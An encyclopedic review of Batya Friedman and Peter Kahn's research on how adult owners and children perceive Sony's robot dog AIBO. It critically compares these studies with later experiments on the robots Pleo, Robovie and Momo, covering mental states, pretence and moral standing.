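# Batya Friedman and Peter Kahn's studies of children, adults and the robot dog AIBO

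## AIBO, the researchers and their study of adult owners

AIBO is a robot dog that the Japanese electronics company Sony first sold in 1999. It moves by itself, responds to touch and speech, and seeks out a ball. In the 2000s Batya Friedman, an information scientist, and Peter Kahn, a developmental psychologist, led a series of studies of whether people thought AIBO was alive, credited it with a mind, treated it as a companion, or felt that they owed it decent treatment. They began with adult owners who talked about their AIBOs online, and went on to experiments with children. The adults wrote readily about the robot's feelings and companionship, but few wrote that it had rights or deserved respect. Much of the later argument is over how to interpret this difference.

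### The robot

The first AIBO went on sale in June 1999. Sony offered only 3,000 units in Japan, and they sold out in 20 minutes, according to Web Japan's *Sony's New Lion Robot* (2000). For the second generation, Sony took reservations from 16 November 2000 and built as many robots as people ordered. Preschool children later met this second model, the ERS-210, in Friedman and Kahn's laboratory. It cost $1,500 in the United States and ¥150,000 in Japan at launch, and the dollar price later fell to $1,299, according to a fan-written page, Miraheze's *ERS-210*.

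For that money the buyer got a machine with 20 joints, touch sensors on its head, chin and back, and coloured lights on its face and tail that blinked in patterns meant to look like emotions. It could learn a name from its owner and answer to it with an electronic sound. A fully "matured" robot could recognise about 50 simple words, according to a trade notice, *Sony débuts latest AIBO entertainment robot in the USA with voice recognition* (2001). The maturing came from AIBO Life, a program Sony sold separately, which let the robot choose its own actions and develop from infant to adult behaviour as people spent time with it. This is the manufacturer's description, and words like "matured" are partly marketing.

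Sony stopped making AIBO in 2006, after selling about 150,000, and stopped repairing it in 2014. Segarra (2018) reported in *Fortune* that some owners bought spare parts on eBay and held funerals for robots that nobody could fix. Owners in Japan held roughly 700 Buddhist memorial services for AIBOs between 2015 and 2018, according to *The imaginary nature of human-AI relationships* (2026). Sony relaunched AIBO in Japan in January 2018 and had sold 20,000 there by August. The new model, the ERS-1000, has cameras for recognising faces and objects, according to *Social bonding between humans, animals, and robots* (2025), so it is more capable than the AIBO in the studies of the 2000s.

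### The researchers and what they already believed

Friedman was an associate professor in the University of Washington's Information School, and Kahn was a research associate professor of psychology there. Jennifer Hagman, then an undergraduate at the university, worked with them on the study of adult owners. For research with older children, they worked with Gail Melson and Alan Beck at Purdue University. Beck had pioneered studies of how children interact with live pets, and Melson had written a book on animals in children's lives. The AIBO studies predate the University of Washington's Tech Policy Lab, with which Friedman is associated. In 2017 the lab issued a guide that she co-wrote, according to Value Sensitive Design's *All publications, sorted by year*.

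The group worked within value sensitive design, an approach to technology that emerged in the 1990s. Its practitioners try to account for human values such as privacy, trust and dignity throughout the design of a system. They combine philosophical analysis of the values at stake, empirical study of how people respond to a technology, and technical work on the system itself. The AIBO studies belong mostly to the empirical part.

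In 1992, before they studied AIBO, Friedman and Kahn argued that computers, in any material and structure then conceivable, are not social agents. Sony's sales literature described AIBO as "a true companion with real emotions and instinct". The 1992 argument implies that this description is wrong, and the group drew that conclusion on its project page, University of Washington's *Value Sensitive Design Theory & Methods*, where it called Sony's claims "epistemologically false".

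They added that this might not matter psychologically. Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass had argued in *The Media Equation* (1996) that people treat computers and other media much as they treat real people. An owner could know that AIBO runs on software and still respond to it as if it were an animal. The studies address what people take the robot to be, not what it is. Whatever its results, a survey of owners' opinions could not have shown that Sony's claim was true or confirmed the 1992 argument. That argument covers computers as people conceived of them at the time and leaves open the question of later machines.

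### The categories

The researchers created categories for what the adults wrote and largely reused them for what the children said. Forum members wrote whatever they liked, so the questions the researchers later asked children illustrate the categories most clearly. Most of the questions below come from the project page or from *Robotic Pets in the Lives of Preschool Children* (Kahn, Friedman and colleagues, 2004).

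| Category | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Technological essences | Being a machine by nature or in its parts | A statement that AIBO has a battery |
| Lifelike essences | Having the body or nature of an animal | "Does AIBO have a stomach?" |
| Animacy | Being alive | "Can AIBO die?" |
| Mental states | Intentions, feelings and thoughts | "Can AIBO feel scared?" |
| Social rapport | Companionship or friendship, in either direction | "Can you be a friend to AIBO?" |
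| Moral standing | A claim to consideration for its own sake | "Is it OK to leave AIBO alone for a week?" |
| Moral accountability | Being open to blame for what it does | AIBO knocks over a glass of water: "Should AIBO be blamed?" |
| Attempt at reciprocity | A child responds to the robot or toy and expects a response in kind | A child puts a ball in front of AIBO and says "Kick it!" |

The researchers coded attempts at reciprocity from video of the children's play, because these attempts are behavior. The other categories apply to what people say or write.

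In the adult study, the researchers put both moral standing and moral accountability under the heading of moral standing. The two are easy to confuse, but they are different, since a newborn baby, for example, has a strong claim to care even though nobody blames it for anything.

### What owners wrote in the forums

For the adult study, *Hardware companions?*, Friedman, Kahn and Hagman (2003) analysed unprompted posts by 182 people in three established online forums about AIBO. They first read a pilot sample of the posts and based the categories in their coding manual partly on it. Harris (2022), in *The History of AI Rights Research*, suggests that moral standing may have become a category because owners were already raising the subject, but allows for other influences, including Friedman's earlier work on ethics in computing.

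One posting shows how the coding works and where it gets difficult. An owner wrote, "I feel I care about him as a pal", and then added, "not as a cool piece of technology". A press release from the University of Washington quotes the remark, and the researchers used part of it as the title of their first report. The word "pal" counts as social rapport. The second half touches on technological essences, because the owner acknowledges that AIBO is technology but denies caring about it for that reason. "Him" hints at lifelike qualities. The owner attributes no mental states to AIBO and describes only his or her own feelings. Moral standing is harder to code, because "care about" could mean concern for AIBO's own sake or just the fondness people have for an old car. Coders have to decide such cases, so the percentages depend partly on their judgment.

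Of the participants, 75% wrote about AIBO in terms of technological essences, 60% attributed mental states to it, 59% expressed social rapport with it and 49% wrote about it in terms of lifelike essences. Only 12% said it had moral standing.

Published accounts of the study give different totals for the number of postings analysed. Friedman and colleagues give 6,438, and Melson, Kahn and colleagues (2009) repeat that number in *Robotic Pets in Human Lives*. The group's project page gives 3,119, from the same 182 people, with a mean of 17 postings per person. That mean fits the smaller total, since 6,438 postings would average about 35 per person. Perhaps the researchers collected the larger number and analysed only the postings relevant to their questions, or perhaps they added material after a first pass. The accounts don't include an explanation for the difference.

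It is also somewhat unclear whether the percentages are shares of people or of postings, but they are very probably shares of people. Harris quotes the paper's phrase "few members (12%)", and a 2004 Christian Science Monitor article, *If you kick a robotic dog, is it wrong?*, also reported the result as a proportion of owners. If so, the disagreement over the number of postings matters less than it seems to, because the base is 182 people either way, and 12% of them is about 22.

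The percentages for technological and lifelike essences are shares of members and add up to 124%, so at least 24% of the members must have written about AIBO in both ways. In their preliminary report of 2002, Kahn, Friedman and Hagman gave 79% for essences of either kind, 60% for what they then called agency and 59% for social standing. The last two figures match the later ones for mental states and social rapport, which suggests that the underlying data are the same. If they are, about 45% of the members wrote of both kinds of essence, and only about 4% wrote of lifelike essences without mentioning technological ones.

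Harris reproduces the paper's breakdown of the 12%. Of all members, 7% wrote of AIBO as engendering moral regard, 4% as a recipient of moral care, 3% as having rights or as something that ought to have them, and 3% as deserving respect. Another 1% wrote of it as morally responsible and 1% as morally blameworthy. These add up to more than 12%, so some members must appear in more than one category. At most 2%, or three or four people, wrote of AIBO as accountable, so the 12% figure almost entirely reflects consideration for the robot.

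The researchers were struck by how far the 12% figure for moral standing fell below the others. At least 48% of the members must have attributed mental states to AIBO somewhere in their postings without ever affirming its moral standing. Kahn's earlier work on people's relationship with nature had led the group to expect otherwise. On that account, people's ideas about what an animal is, what it intends and how one can be friends with it form the basis of a moral attitude towards it, and then become bound up with that attitude. Members seemed to have such ideas about AIBO, but mostly without the moral attitude. The researchers worried about this, chiefly for children, but also saw a possible benefit for elderly people who can no longer look after a live animal.

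### How much the figures can bear

The people in the study were enthusiasts who had bought an expensive robot dog, or were interested enough in one to join a forum about it, and who chose to post there. How often they attributed feelings and friendship to AIBO is therefore poor evidence about adults in general, who would presumably do so less often. If anything, this selection makes the result on moral standing more striking, since even enthusiasts seldom said that AIBO had it.

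Few forum members affirmed that AIBO has moral standing, but this doesn't show that the rest denied it. The university's press office wrote in 2002 that people "didn't believe" that AIBO deserves respect or has rights, which the study cannot support. Nobody asked the forum members whether it would be wrong to hit their robots, and an owner who thought so might never have had a reason to write it. The children were asked, and far more of them affirmed moral standing. The most useful comparison would be with a forum for owners of live dogs. Nearly all of them would agree that a dog deserves care, but probably very few say so in a thread about leads or dog food. Without a figure from such a forum, we can't tell how low 12% is.

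The percentages also depend partly on how much members wrote. The median member posted four times and the most prolific 285 times. Someone who posts that often has many more chances to mention a battery, a mood or a right. Each percentage is therefore best read as a minimum. It is probably close to the true figure for technological essences, which come up whenever something breaks, but could be far below it for moral standing.

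Forum members might write this way about any gadget they like. Researchers in Switzerland later tested this by comparing forums about AIBO, the Roomba robotic vacuum cleaner and the iPad. They took 250 postings from each, divided them into shorter segments, discarded the irrelevant ones and marked which of the remaining 1,208 contained anthropomorphic language. They counted a segment if, for example, the writer gave the device a name, a gender, a feeling or an intention, or described it as one of the family. Such language appeared in 56.6% of the segments about AIBO, 11.7% of those about the Roomba and 2.2% of those about the iPad.

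These are shares of segments, so they cannot be compared directly with the 60% of people who attributed mental states to AIBO in the earlier study. Still, the difference between the devices is large. A Roomba also moves about the house by itself, yet its owners wrote about it more as iPad owners write about an iPad, so moving autonomously is evidently not enough to make owners anthropomorphize a device. The Swiss group suspected that what people do with the device matters, because a Roomba works best when nobody is around, while AIBO's only purpose is to interact with its owner. In the AIBO forum, the anthropomorphic share was highest, at 94.7%, in segments about how people used the robot, and it was still 48.4% in segments about technical matters.

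The Swiss researchers questioned their own count, because an owner who mentions AIBO's ears may just be using the obvious word for two ear-shaped pieces of plastic. The same doubt applies equally to the 49% figure for lifelike essences. Members of each forum may also share habits of speech, which newcomers pick up whatever they privately think. The comparison did not include moral standing, so it can't be used to check the 12% figure.

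## Two experiments with children: a robot dog against a stuffed dog and a live dog

The researchers had only read what forum members wrote, but in two experiments they questioned children and watched them with AIBO. In one, preschoolers met AIBO and a stuffed dog. They gave nearly the same answers about both but treated them quite differently. In the other, schoolchildren met AIBO and a live dog. Few thought the robot was alive, yet most said it was not OK to mistreat it.

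### How the preschool study worked

Severson and Carlson (2010), in *Behaving as or behaving as if?*, review evidence that preschool children already know a good deal about the difference between animals and artefacts. Two-year-olds are surprised when an artefact moves on its own, and three-year-olds say that animals, but not artefacts, grow, breathe and have feelings. AIBO complicates this distinction for them because it is an artefact that walks on its own.

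Kahn and colleagues recruited 80 children, 40 of them aged 34 to 50 months and 40 aged 58 to 74 months, with equal numbers of boys and girls in each group. Each child came alone for about 45 minutes and spent part of that time with AIBO and part with Shanti, a plush dog that was also black and about the same size. The researchers counterbalanced the order, so tiredness or excitement should have affected the children's responses to both dogs about equally. They published the results in a short conference paper in 2004 and a journal article in 2006.

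With each dog, the child first played freely for two or three minutes. An interviewer then asked questions while the child kept playing, because the researchers thought answers given during play would be closer to everyday life. They divided the children at random into two groups to keep the session short. One group answered 10 questions about each dog's lifelike essences, which the paper calls biological properties, and its mental states. For example, the interviewer said, "This is a dog biscuit. Do you think AIBO will eat this?" The other group answered 12 questions about social rapport and moral standing, such as "Do you think it's OK that I hit AIBO?" All 80 children answered five questions about animacy.

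Because the researchers split the questions, no preschooler answered questions about both mental states and moral standing. The experiment therefore could not show whether the same child would affirm one without the other, as many forum members had.

A second person recoded 17.5% of the data to check the coding of the answers and the video, and the two coders agreed well. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when coders agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they agree perfectly, was .85 for the answers and .76 for the behaviour. Behaviour was harder to code because, to record an attempt at reciprocity, the coder had to judge that the child expected a response.

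### What the preschoolers said

The researchers averaged the children's answers within each type of question. The table shows how often the children said each dog had the property.

| | AIBO | Stuffed dog |
|---|---|---|
| Animacy | 25% | 20% |
| Lifelike essences | 46% | 48% |
| Mental states | 66% | 64% |
| Social rapport | 76% | 82% |
| Moral standing | 63% | 67% |

The researchers reported no difference between the two dogs. The largest gap in the table is six percentage points, on social rapport. Only about 40 children answered those questions, so the gap amounts to two or three children.

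The children gave slightly more answers supporting moral standing for the plush toy than for AIBO, so the 63% for AIBO is not strong evidence that young children think a robot dog deserves decent treatment. The same caution applies to their answers about mental states and friendship. Features that only AIBO had don't explain why the children answered as they did.

Shen (2015), in *Children’s Conceptions of the Moral Standing of a Humanoid Robot*, a dissertation that Kahn supervised, cites the 2006 article for a higher figure on animacy, with 38% of the children judging that AIBO was alive. The two numbers are probably compatible, because the 25% is an average over five questions, including whether AIBO can die, and the 38% may be the share who answered "alive" when the interviewer asked directly.

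The percentages also depend on how the interviewer phrased the questions, because small children often say yes to an adult. This habit could raise the figures for mental states and social rapport, where "yes" credits AIBO with happiness or friendship, and lower the figure for moral standing, where "yes" means it is OK to hit AIBO. It should affect the answers about both dogs in much the same way, so the comparison between them is more trustworthy than any single percentage.

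### What the preschoolers did

The videos showed large differences. The researchers sorted the children's behaviour into six categories and counted each occurrence.

| Behaviour | Example | AIBO | Stuffed dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration | Inspecting the hindquarters and explaining that the dog is a boy | 221 | 150 |
| Apprehension | Starting back when the dog begins to move | 143 | 1 |
| Affection | Giving the dog a big hug | 294 | 310 |
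| Mistreatment | Swinging the dog overhead and thumping it on the floor | 39 | 184 |
| Endowing with animation | Hopping the dog along towards a toy | 20 | 207 |
| Attempt at reciprocity | Offering the dog something or giving it an order | 683 | 180 |

Attempts at reciprocity account for 683 of the 1,400 behaviours in the AIBO column (49%) and 180 of the 1,032 in the stuffed dog column (17%). The conference paper prints totals slightly lower than these sums, 1,357 and 1,003, and in one place gives 668 attempts at reciprocity with AIBO instead of 683. Shen takes 683 from the later article, so that is probably the correct count. The share for AIBO is between 48% and 50% whichever of the printed numbers are used.

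Since these are counts of acts, a few very active children could have produced most of them. The researchers therefore used a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, comparing each child's count for AIBO with the same child's count for the stuffed dog and ranking the differences by size. Ranking limits the influence of any one child. The difference was statistically significant in every category except affection, where the children hugged, petted and kissed the hard plastic robot about as much as the plush toy.

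Some of the other differences follow almost directly from what the two objects can do. AIBO walks by itself, so a child has little reason to hop it across the floor, and a plush dog is unlikely to startle anyone because it never moves. The count for mistreatment is more informative, but the researchers counted squishing as mistreatment, along with hitting and throwing. Part of the gap between 184 and 39 may exist because children can squish a plush dog but not AIBO.

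A more basic difficulty is that the study can't show which of AIBO's features led preschoolers to treat it differently from a stuffed dog. Unlike the stuffed dog, AIBO moves, responds, makes sounds, and is hard and shiny. To separate the effects of these features, the researchers would have needed further comparisons, such as a toy that moves without responding or a responsive robot that doesn't look like an animal.

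### Older children and a live dog

The experiment with schoolchildren used a live Australian Shepherd instead of the stuffed dog. *Robots as dogs?* (Melson, Kahn and colleagues, 2005) is the preliminary report, and *Children's behavior toward and understanding of robotic and living dogs* (2009) is the full article. The 72 children were in three age groups: 7 to 9, 10 to 12 and 13 to 15. Each child spent 45 minutes with AIBO and 45 minutes with the live dog, according to *What do children make of robot dogs?* (Jarrett, 2009), a summary for the British Psychological Society. AIBO could follow a pink ball and kick or headbutt it, and it could also sit, lie down and offer a paw.

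All of these children said that the Australian Shepherd was alive, and 21% said that AIBO was. On average, 22% credited AIBO with lifelike essences, less than half the share among the preschoolers. But Shen reports that 70% affirmed social rapport with it and 76% affirmed its moral standing. For mental states, Shen gives 56%, citing the preliminary report, while the abstract of the full article puts the figure above 60%. The researchers may have regrouped some answers between the two reports. Severson and Carlson report higher figures for two single questions, with 74% of the children saying AIBO could have feelings and 83% saying it could be their friend.

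The figure for moral standing comes from five questions, all about harm. The interviewer asked whether it was "OK or not OK" to hit each dog. The interviewer also asked whether it would be OK to throw AIBO in the garbage or to destroy it, beginning both questions with "If you decided you did not like AIBO anymore". Kahn, Kanda and colleagues (2012) give this wording in *Robovie, You’ll Have to Go into the Closet Now*, an article about a later, humanoid robot. The researchers counted each "not OK" as affirming moral standing, although a child might also object to wasting an expensive machine.

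By this measure, 86% of the children granted moral standing to the live dog, only 10 percentage points more than the 76% who granted it to AIBO. The figure for the live dog is oddly low. Surely very few children think it acceptable to destroy a dog, so at least one of the other questions must have drawn a fair number of "OK" answers even for the live dog. The answers about AIBO also varied by question. 90% said it would not be all right to destroy AIBO, which leaves an average of about 72% for the other four questions if the 76% is a simple mean. The children were no more willing to allow hitting AIBO than hitting the live dog, so the 10-point gap must come from other questions.

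In December 2002, while the study was still under way, Edward Willett's newspaper-style column *Robot dogs and the people who love them* reported that the children related strongly to AIBO but felt no moral responsibility or concern towards it. This is very different from the published results for the children and sounds more like the adult forum members. Willett may have mixed up the two studies, or the first few interviews may have differed from the rest. He also lists questions about blame and punishment, which concern moral accountability and are not among the five questions about harm.

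The children distinguished the two dogs more clearly in their behaviour than in their moral answers. They spent more time touching the live dog and more time within arm's reach of it. They prodded AIBO and picked it up, as people do when they examine an object. But they were as likely to give commands to AIBO as to the live dog, and Jarrett adds that nearly half of them petted the robot gently at least once, despite its metallic surface.

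Two accounts of the age trend differ but can both be true. Jarrett writes that older children tended in every case to see the robot as less real, while Severson and Carlson write that the answers about being alive, feelings, friendship and destruction did not vary significantly with age. If the age groups were equal, each had 24 children, and a drop from 85% in the youngest group to 65% in the oldest would not be statistically significant. The results therefore support the claim that many teenagers still credited AIBO with feelings and friendship, but not the claim that age made no difference.

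Across the two experiments, the schoolchildren were much less likely than the preschoolers to credit AIBO with lifelike essences (22% against 46%) but more likely to affirm its moral standing (76% against 63%). The older children's belief that it was wrong to harm AIBO evidently did not depend on mistaking it for a biological creature. The comparison is rough, because the questions differed and because the older children compared AIBO with a real dog, while the younger ones compared it with a toy.

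### Results from other groups

Working in Japan, Fujisaki, Kurata and Asao (2007), in *Children's Understanding of "Talking" vs. "Action" Robot Dogs*, videotaped 53 pairs of five- and six-year-olds who played with a robot dog for five minutes and then answered questions about its mind and life. The dog was either AIBO, which makes electronic sounds and moves smoothly, or DOG.COM, which speaks in human words. These children also interacted differently with the two robots but gave similar answers about them in the interviews.

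Half of the Japanese children said that the robot dogs were alive, compared with 38% of the American preschoolers and 21% of the American schoolchildren. On some questions more than 90% attributed mental states to the robots. The studies also differed in the language of the interview, the exact questions, and whether children played alone or in pairs, so the gap may not be due to culture. Age alone doesn't obviously explain it either, since the Japanese children were older than many of the American preschoolers. Within the Japanese group, more six-year-olds than five-year-olds referred to AIBO's mental state, so the tendency to talk about the robot's mind may rise before any decline in later childhood.

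Adults and children may start from different ideas of what AIBO resembles. Bartlett, Estivill-Castro and Seymon (2004), in *Dogs or Robots*, found that children took quickly to the word "dog" and placed AIBO closer to living dogs than to other devices, while adults saw it as more like a machine. The children were not persuaded otherwise even when the researchers set out the characteristics that define a robot. This is consistent with the schoolchildren's view that AIBO was not alive, because a child can think a robot is more like a dog than like a toaster without thinking it is alive. But it makes an interviewer's choice of words important. The interviewer in the preschool study talked about a "dog biscuit" and a "doggie toy", which may have encouraged the children to answer as if they were talking about a dog.

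One way around this problem is to listen to children without asking them questions. Howard and Vick (2010), in *Does it bite?*, recorded what 19 preschoolers said when they met a metallic robot dog called Teksta, a fluffy squirrel-like robot called Scoozie, two kinds of insect and a West Highland Terrier. Most of the children's comments were about biology. They used psychological terms mainly for the terrier and the fluffy robot, and hardly at all for the metallic one. Teksta is not AIBO, and the group was small, but the result is a reason for caution about the finding that 66% of preschoolers attributed mental states to AIBO when an adult asked them about it. The children also responded much more warmly to the fluffy robot than to the metallic one, so the difference in texture between AIBO and a plush dog could well have affected how children behaved with them.

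### One visit with an unfamiliar machine

The most serious limit on both American experiments is that each child met AIBO only once. The preschoolers had less than 45 minutes, split between two dogs and an interview, while the schoolchildren had 45 minutes with each dog. The 143 signs of apprehension are about what one would expect from small children seeing a robot dog stand up for the first time, and a child who lived with AIBO would presumably soon stop flinching. Attempts at reciprocity might fade once a child learned how few offers AIBO responds to, or increase as the child discovered which ones work. Answers about friendship are even harder to interpret, because "Can AIBO be your friend?" is a question about the future, and a child who says yes in the first hour might lose interest later.

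Ribi, Yokoyama and Turner (2008) followed children for longer in *Comparison of Children's Behavior toward Sony's Robotic Dog AIBO*. They visited 14 children aged three to six in Zurich once a week, with a live dog for 11 weeks and then with AIBO for another 11. The children refused to take part in 18.2% of the sessions with the live dog (about 28 of 154) and 30.5% of those with AIBO (about 47 of 154). But when they did take part, they approached AIBO significantly more often than they approached the live dog. The dog also approached the children of its own accord, but only 24 times in 126 sessions, so this probably explains little of the difference.

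The refusals and the approaches are both hard to interpret because AIBO always came second, and the researchers, who called their work a pilot study, had no other group of children who met it first. The refusals may suggest that AIBO's appeal wears off, and the approaches that it doesn't. But by the twelfth week, the children may also have been tired of the visits, which would increase refusals, or more at ease with the visitors, which would make the willing ones bolder.

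## Whether children meant what they said about the robot

About two-thirds of the preschoolers said AIBO had mental states, but nearly as many said the same of a stuffed dog. They probably didn't mean all of these answers literally. Psychologists have offered three explanations: the children were playing along with a character, they were making a mistake about living things that they would outgrow, or they were starting to see robots as a new kind of thing. Later experiments with other robots suggest that pretence explains the preschoolers' answers better than the schoolchildren's, and that teenagers are less likely than younger children to think a robot can be wronged.

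### Three readings of the same answers

Herbert Clark, a psychologist at Stanford University, proposed the first explanation in a keynote address, *Talking as if* (Clark, 2008). He argued that designers should aim for robots that people can talk to as they talk to characters, by which he means moving depictions of people. He considered it unrealistic to aim for humanoid robots that people can talk to just as they talk to each other. He later developed the idea with Kerstin Fischer, who studies how people use language with technology, in *Social robots as depictions of social agents* (Clark and Fischer, 2023). On their account, summarised by Stanford News (2023), people interpret a social robot much as they interpret a puppet or an actor on stage.

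A child who says AIBO is scared may be talking about the dog that the machine depicts, and so be neither lying nor confused, just as a theatre audience can fear for King Lear while knowing that the actor will go home after the play. This easily explains the answers about the stuffed dog, because a plush toy depicts a dog too. It also allows for strong feelings, since Severson and Carlson note that being moved by a story is poor evidence that someone has mistaken it for reality. They add that about two-thirds of children aged three to seven engage in imaginary play, which includes giving personalities to objects.

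The second explanation is that children apply what they know about animals to a machine that resembles one. A child may know that AIBO isn't alive and still assume that anything that walks up and responds can be hurt. If so, these beliefs should fade as children learn how machines work. Severson and Carlson accept this as a fair test, but cite contrary evidence from a 1995 study by Scaife and van Duuren. In that study, children of 5 said a robot had no brain, while children of 7 and 11 said it had one, though not quite like a person's.

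Kahn's group proposed the third explanation, a new ontological category, meaning a basic kind of thing in people's minds alongside living beings and ordinary objects. In their 2004 paper, they compared asking whether AIBO is alive with showing someone an orange object and asking whether it is red or yellow. Orange is something of both, and English has a separate word for it. They contrasted this with a tossed salad, in which anyone can pick out the red leaves from the green. They thought people experience a robot as something new rather than as a mixture of parts.

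When Melson and colleagues brought the three AIBO studies together in 2009, they described people's responses as "hybrid". People treated AIBO as a technological artefact that also had some attributes of a living animal, such as mental states. This is a weaker claim than saying that people saw AIBO as a new kind of thing, because a child might class AIBO as a machine and still attribute feelings to it. The preschoolers also attributed the same mixture of properties to the stuffed dog, and nobody thinks plush toys are a new kind of thing. A mixture of answers is therefore not enough to establish a new category.

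### What flinching shows

In 2004, Kahn and colleagues considered whether the preschoolers were simply playing an imaginary game with both dogs. They doubted it because the children behaved so differently with each. The researchers took flinching, for instance, as "evidence that the children believed that AIBO could be a threat".

This inference is weak. AIBO moves and a stuffed dog doesn't, so the comparison can't distinguish a belief about AIBO from a reaction to sudden movement. In the paper's example, a child touches AIBO's head and is startled when it starts to move. A jack-in-the-box would have the same effect. The researchers also counted wariness, such as deliberately moving away. This is better evidence of what a child thinks, but the paper gives only a combined total for startled and wary behavior. Even a wary child need not think that AIBO has a mind, since a child might also be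 wary of a lawnmower.

Attempts at reciprocity are better evidence, because they involve expecting a response. But the expectation was often correct. AIBO really did kick balls, so a child who put a ball in front of it and said "Kick it!" may just have noticed what it does. Clark's account also predicts that children would wait for AIBO to respond, as they do when talking to a puppet on someone else's hand. With the stuffed dog, they would supply the response themselves, as they do with a puppet on their own hand.

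Rachel Severson, who had worked with Kahn, later compared how children played with an actual puppet and with Pleo, a 15-inch robot baby dinosaur with touch sensors and a camera in its nose. Pleo moves rather like a kitten and sometimes curls up and falls asleep, according to the radio station KNKX (2013). Barker, Severson and Lindner (2018), in *Children's Understanding of Robots*, report results for 90 children aged 5, 7 and 9. The children spent 39% of their free play with the puppet pretending, but only 7% of their free play with Pleo. They spent 23% of their time with Pleo attempting reciprocity.

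The researchers concluded that the children were not simply pretending with the robot. However, they measured pretence by comparing how much the children animated each object, and that comparison is as poor for Pleo as it was for AIBO. The interviews are more informative. These children attributed more life, perception and mental states to Pleo than to the puppet, whereas the preschoolers had not distinguished AIBO from the stuffed dog in this way.

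### Asking children whether they were pretending

In their 2012 article on the humanoid robot Robovie, Kahn and colleagues gave three replies to Clark. The first was that children mostly kept to their claims for over an hour, even when an interviewer pressed them to explain. But a child can give reasons while still pretending. The second was that they had evidence from both behaviour and interviews. This counts against pretence only if pretending children would have behaved differently, which is the point in dispute.

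Their third reply was an experiment from Severson's 2010 dissertation. She interviewed 52 children aged 7 and 10 about Pleo, a dog, a stuffed animal, a tree and a computer. When a child said one of them had an ability, such as feeling a touch, she asked whether the child had to pretend this. According to Kahn and colleagues, the children were pretending about things like the stuffed dog, but not about Pleo.

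According to Shen, however, pretence did not differ significantly across the five entities and explained little of what the children said about any of them, including the stuffed animal. This surprised Severson, who concluded that her method had probably not measured children's tendency to pretend. Shen's account is more detailed and includes this unwelcome result, so it is probably more accurate. If so, the question about pretending can't show that the children were serious about Pleo, because there was too little pretence about the stuffed animal to show that the question could detect it.

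The experiment is still evidence that the children were not pretending. If they had been playing a game, they would probably have included the stuffed animal, which is an obvious thing to pretend about, but they attributed very little to it. By contrast, 79% credited Pleo with perception, 60% with psychological states and 55% with moral standing, even though only 6% gave it biological properties.

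None of this fully answers Clark. A theatregoer can say that Lear is sad without pretending, and would probably deny pretending. Kahn and colleagues discuss a similar difficulty, using the example of a minister who preaches for years while privately doubting that God exists. They concede that it is hard to know what someone believes when everything that person says and does fits the belief they profess, but they doubt that many people would keep up such a role with robots.

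### Why 12% and 76% are not comparable

In the AIBO forums, 12% of the adults wrote that the robot had moral standing, while 76% of the schoolchildren affirmed it. The first figure comes from remarks that forum members happened to make, and the second is an average of answers to direct questions about harming the robot, so the gap does not show that children are six times as likely as adults to believe it. The forum category also included moral accountability, which the children's questions left out, though this barely affects the forum figure.

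The children's figure may also include objections to waste. Kahn and colleagues acknowledged in 2012 that a child could object to destroying an expensive computer without thinking anyone owes the computer anything. Shen adds that some children may have been thinking of how angry their parents would be. The 2009 synthesis calls the result on moral standing "difficult to interpret".

### The robot in the closet

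In the 2012 study, the group tried to find a better measure. Ninety children, 30 each aged 9, 12 and 15, spent about 15 minutes with Robovie. It showed them an aquarium, played a guessing game with them and asked for a hug, and 94% of them hugged it. Then a second experimenter interrupted the game and told Robovie to go into a closet. Robovie said that this was unfair, that the experimenter had hurt its feelings and that it was scared of the dark closet, but the experimenter put it in anyway.

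In the interview afterwards, 54% of the children said it was not all right to have put Robovie in the closet. 98% said the same about a person in a similar situation, and nobody objected to putting a broom in a closet. The researchers then applied a stricter test. The child had to say that the act was wrong, that it would still be wrong in a country where people did it all the time, and that the reason was fairness to the robot or its welfare. Only 31% passed for Robovie, but even for a person only 74% passed, so the test misses some genuine moral objections.

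The children's other answers varied greatly with the question.

| | Age 9 | Age 12 | Age 15 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robovie has feelings | 67% | 70% | 43% | 60% |
| Robovie can be a friend | 83% | 87% | 60% | 77% |
| Wrong to put it in the closet | 57% | 70% | 37% | 54% |
| A person cannot own it | 13% | 20% | 10% | 14% |
| A person cannot sell it | 17% | 12% | 3% | 11% |
| It should be paid for its work | 50% | 50% | 24% | 42% |
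| It should have a vote | 53% | 27% | 20% | 33% |
| Wrong for aliens to sell it | 70% | 73% | 47% | 63% |

The last question came from a story in which aliens land on an Earth that has robots but no people. The researchers wanted to know whether children would still object to mistreating a robot when no human interests were affected. Many more children objected to aliens selling Robovie (63%) than to a person selling it (11%). They may have cared about the robot more when no human owned it. But a story about aliens also makes it easy for children to treat Robovie as a character, so Clark's account explains the difference equally well.

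When asked whether Robovie was a living being, 14% of the children said yes, 48% said no and 38% would not choose. One child called it "half living, half not". These answers are the researchers' best evidence for the orange analogy, although some of the children who would not choose may have been unsure.

Two features of the experiment probably raised the figures for Robovie. First, hidden operators controlled its movements and speech, which made it far more capable in conversation than any robot of the time. When the interviewer mentioned another child's suggestion that a person at a computer was controlling it, 81% of the children disagreed. Second, Robovie objected aloud to being put in the closet, while the person and the broom were hypothetical. Children appealed to fairness more often for the robot (35%) than for the person (10%), as one would expect if some of them were repeating Robovie's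 complaint. A version in which Robovie went into the closet silently would have tested this.

### Hitting a robot with no hidden operator

Shen avoided the first problem by using a cheap commercial robot with no operator. The 120 children were aged 8 to 9 or 14 to 15. Half of each age group met the robot, a foot-high humanoid with an iPhone for a face, which Shen called Momo. The other half met the same program on an iPhone in a stand. The conversation was limited, and Shen made sure every child saw at least two exchanges fail. Then a research assistant came in, asked Momo "How are you?" five times without a proper answer, and hit it on the head with a book. Momo said it had lost some memory.

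The table shows how many children said hitting was not all right and how many passed the three-part test. The figures for a person, a pet and a basic phone come from the children who met the robot.

| | Not all right, 8–9 | Not all right, 14–15 | Passed test, 8–9 | Passed test, 14–15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | 100% | 90% | 93% | 43% |
| Program on a stand | 100% | 57% | 47% | 17% |
| Person | 100% | 100% | 100% | 97% |
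| Pet | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Basic phone | 70% | 47% | 3% | 0% |

The answers about the basic phone confirm the worry about the AIBO questions. Across both groups, 64 of the 120 children said it was not all right to hit a basic phone, but only two passed the test by objecting for the phone's own sake. The 76% for AIBO may therefore reflect a good deal of concern for property. Among Shen's teenagers, 27 of the 30 who met the robot objected to hitting it, but only 13 passed the test.

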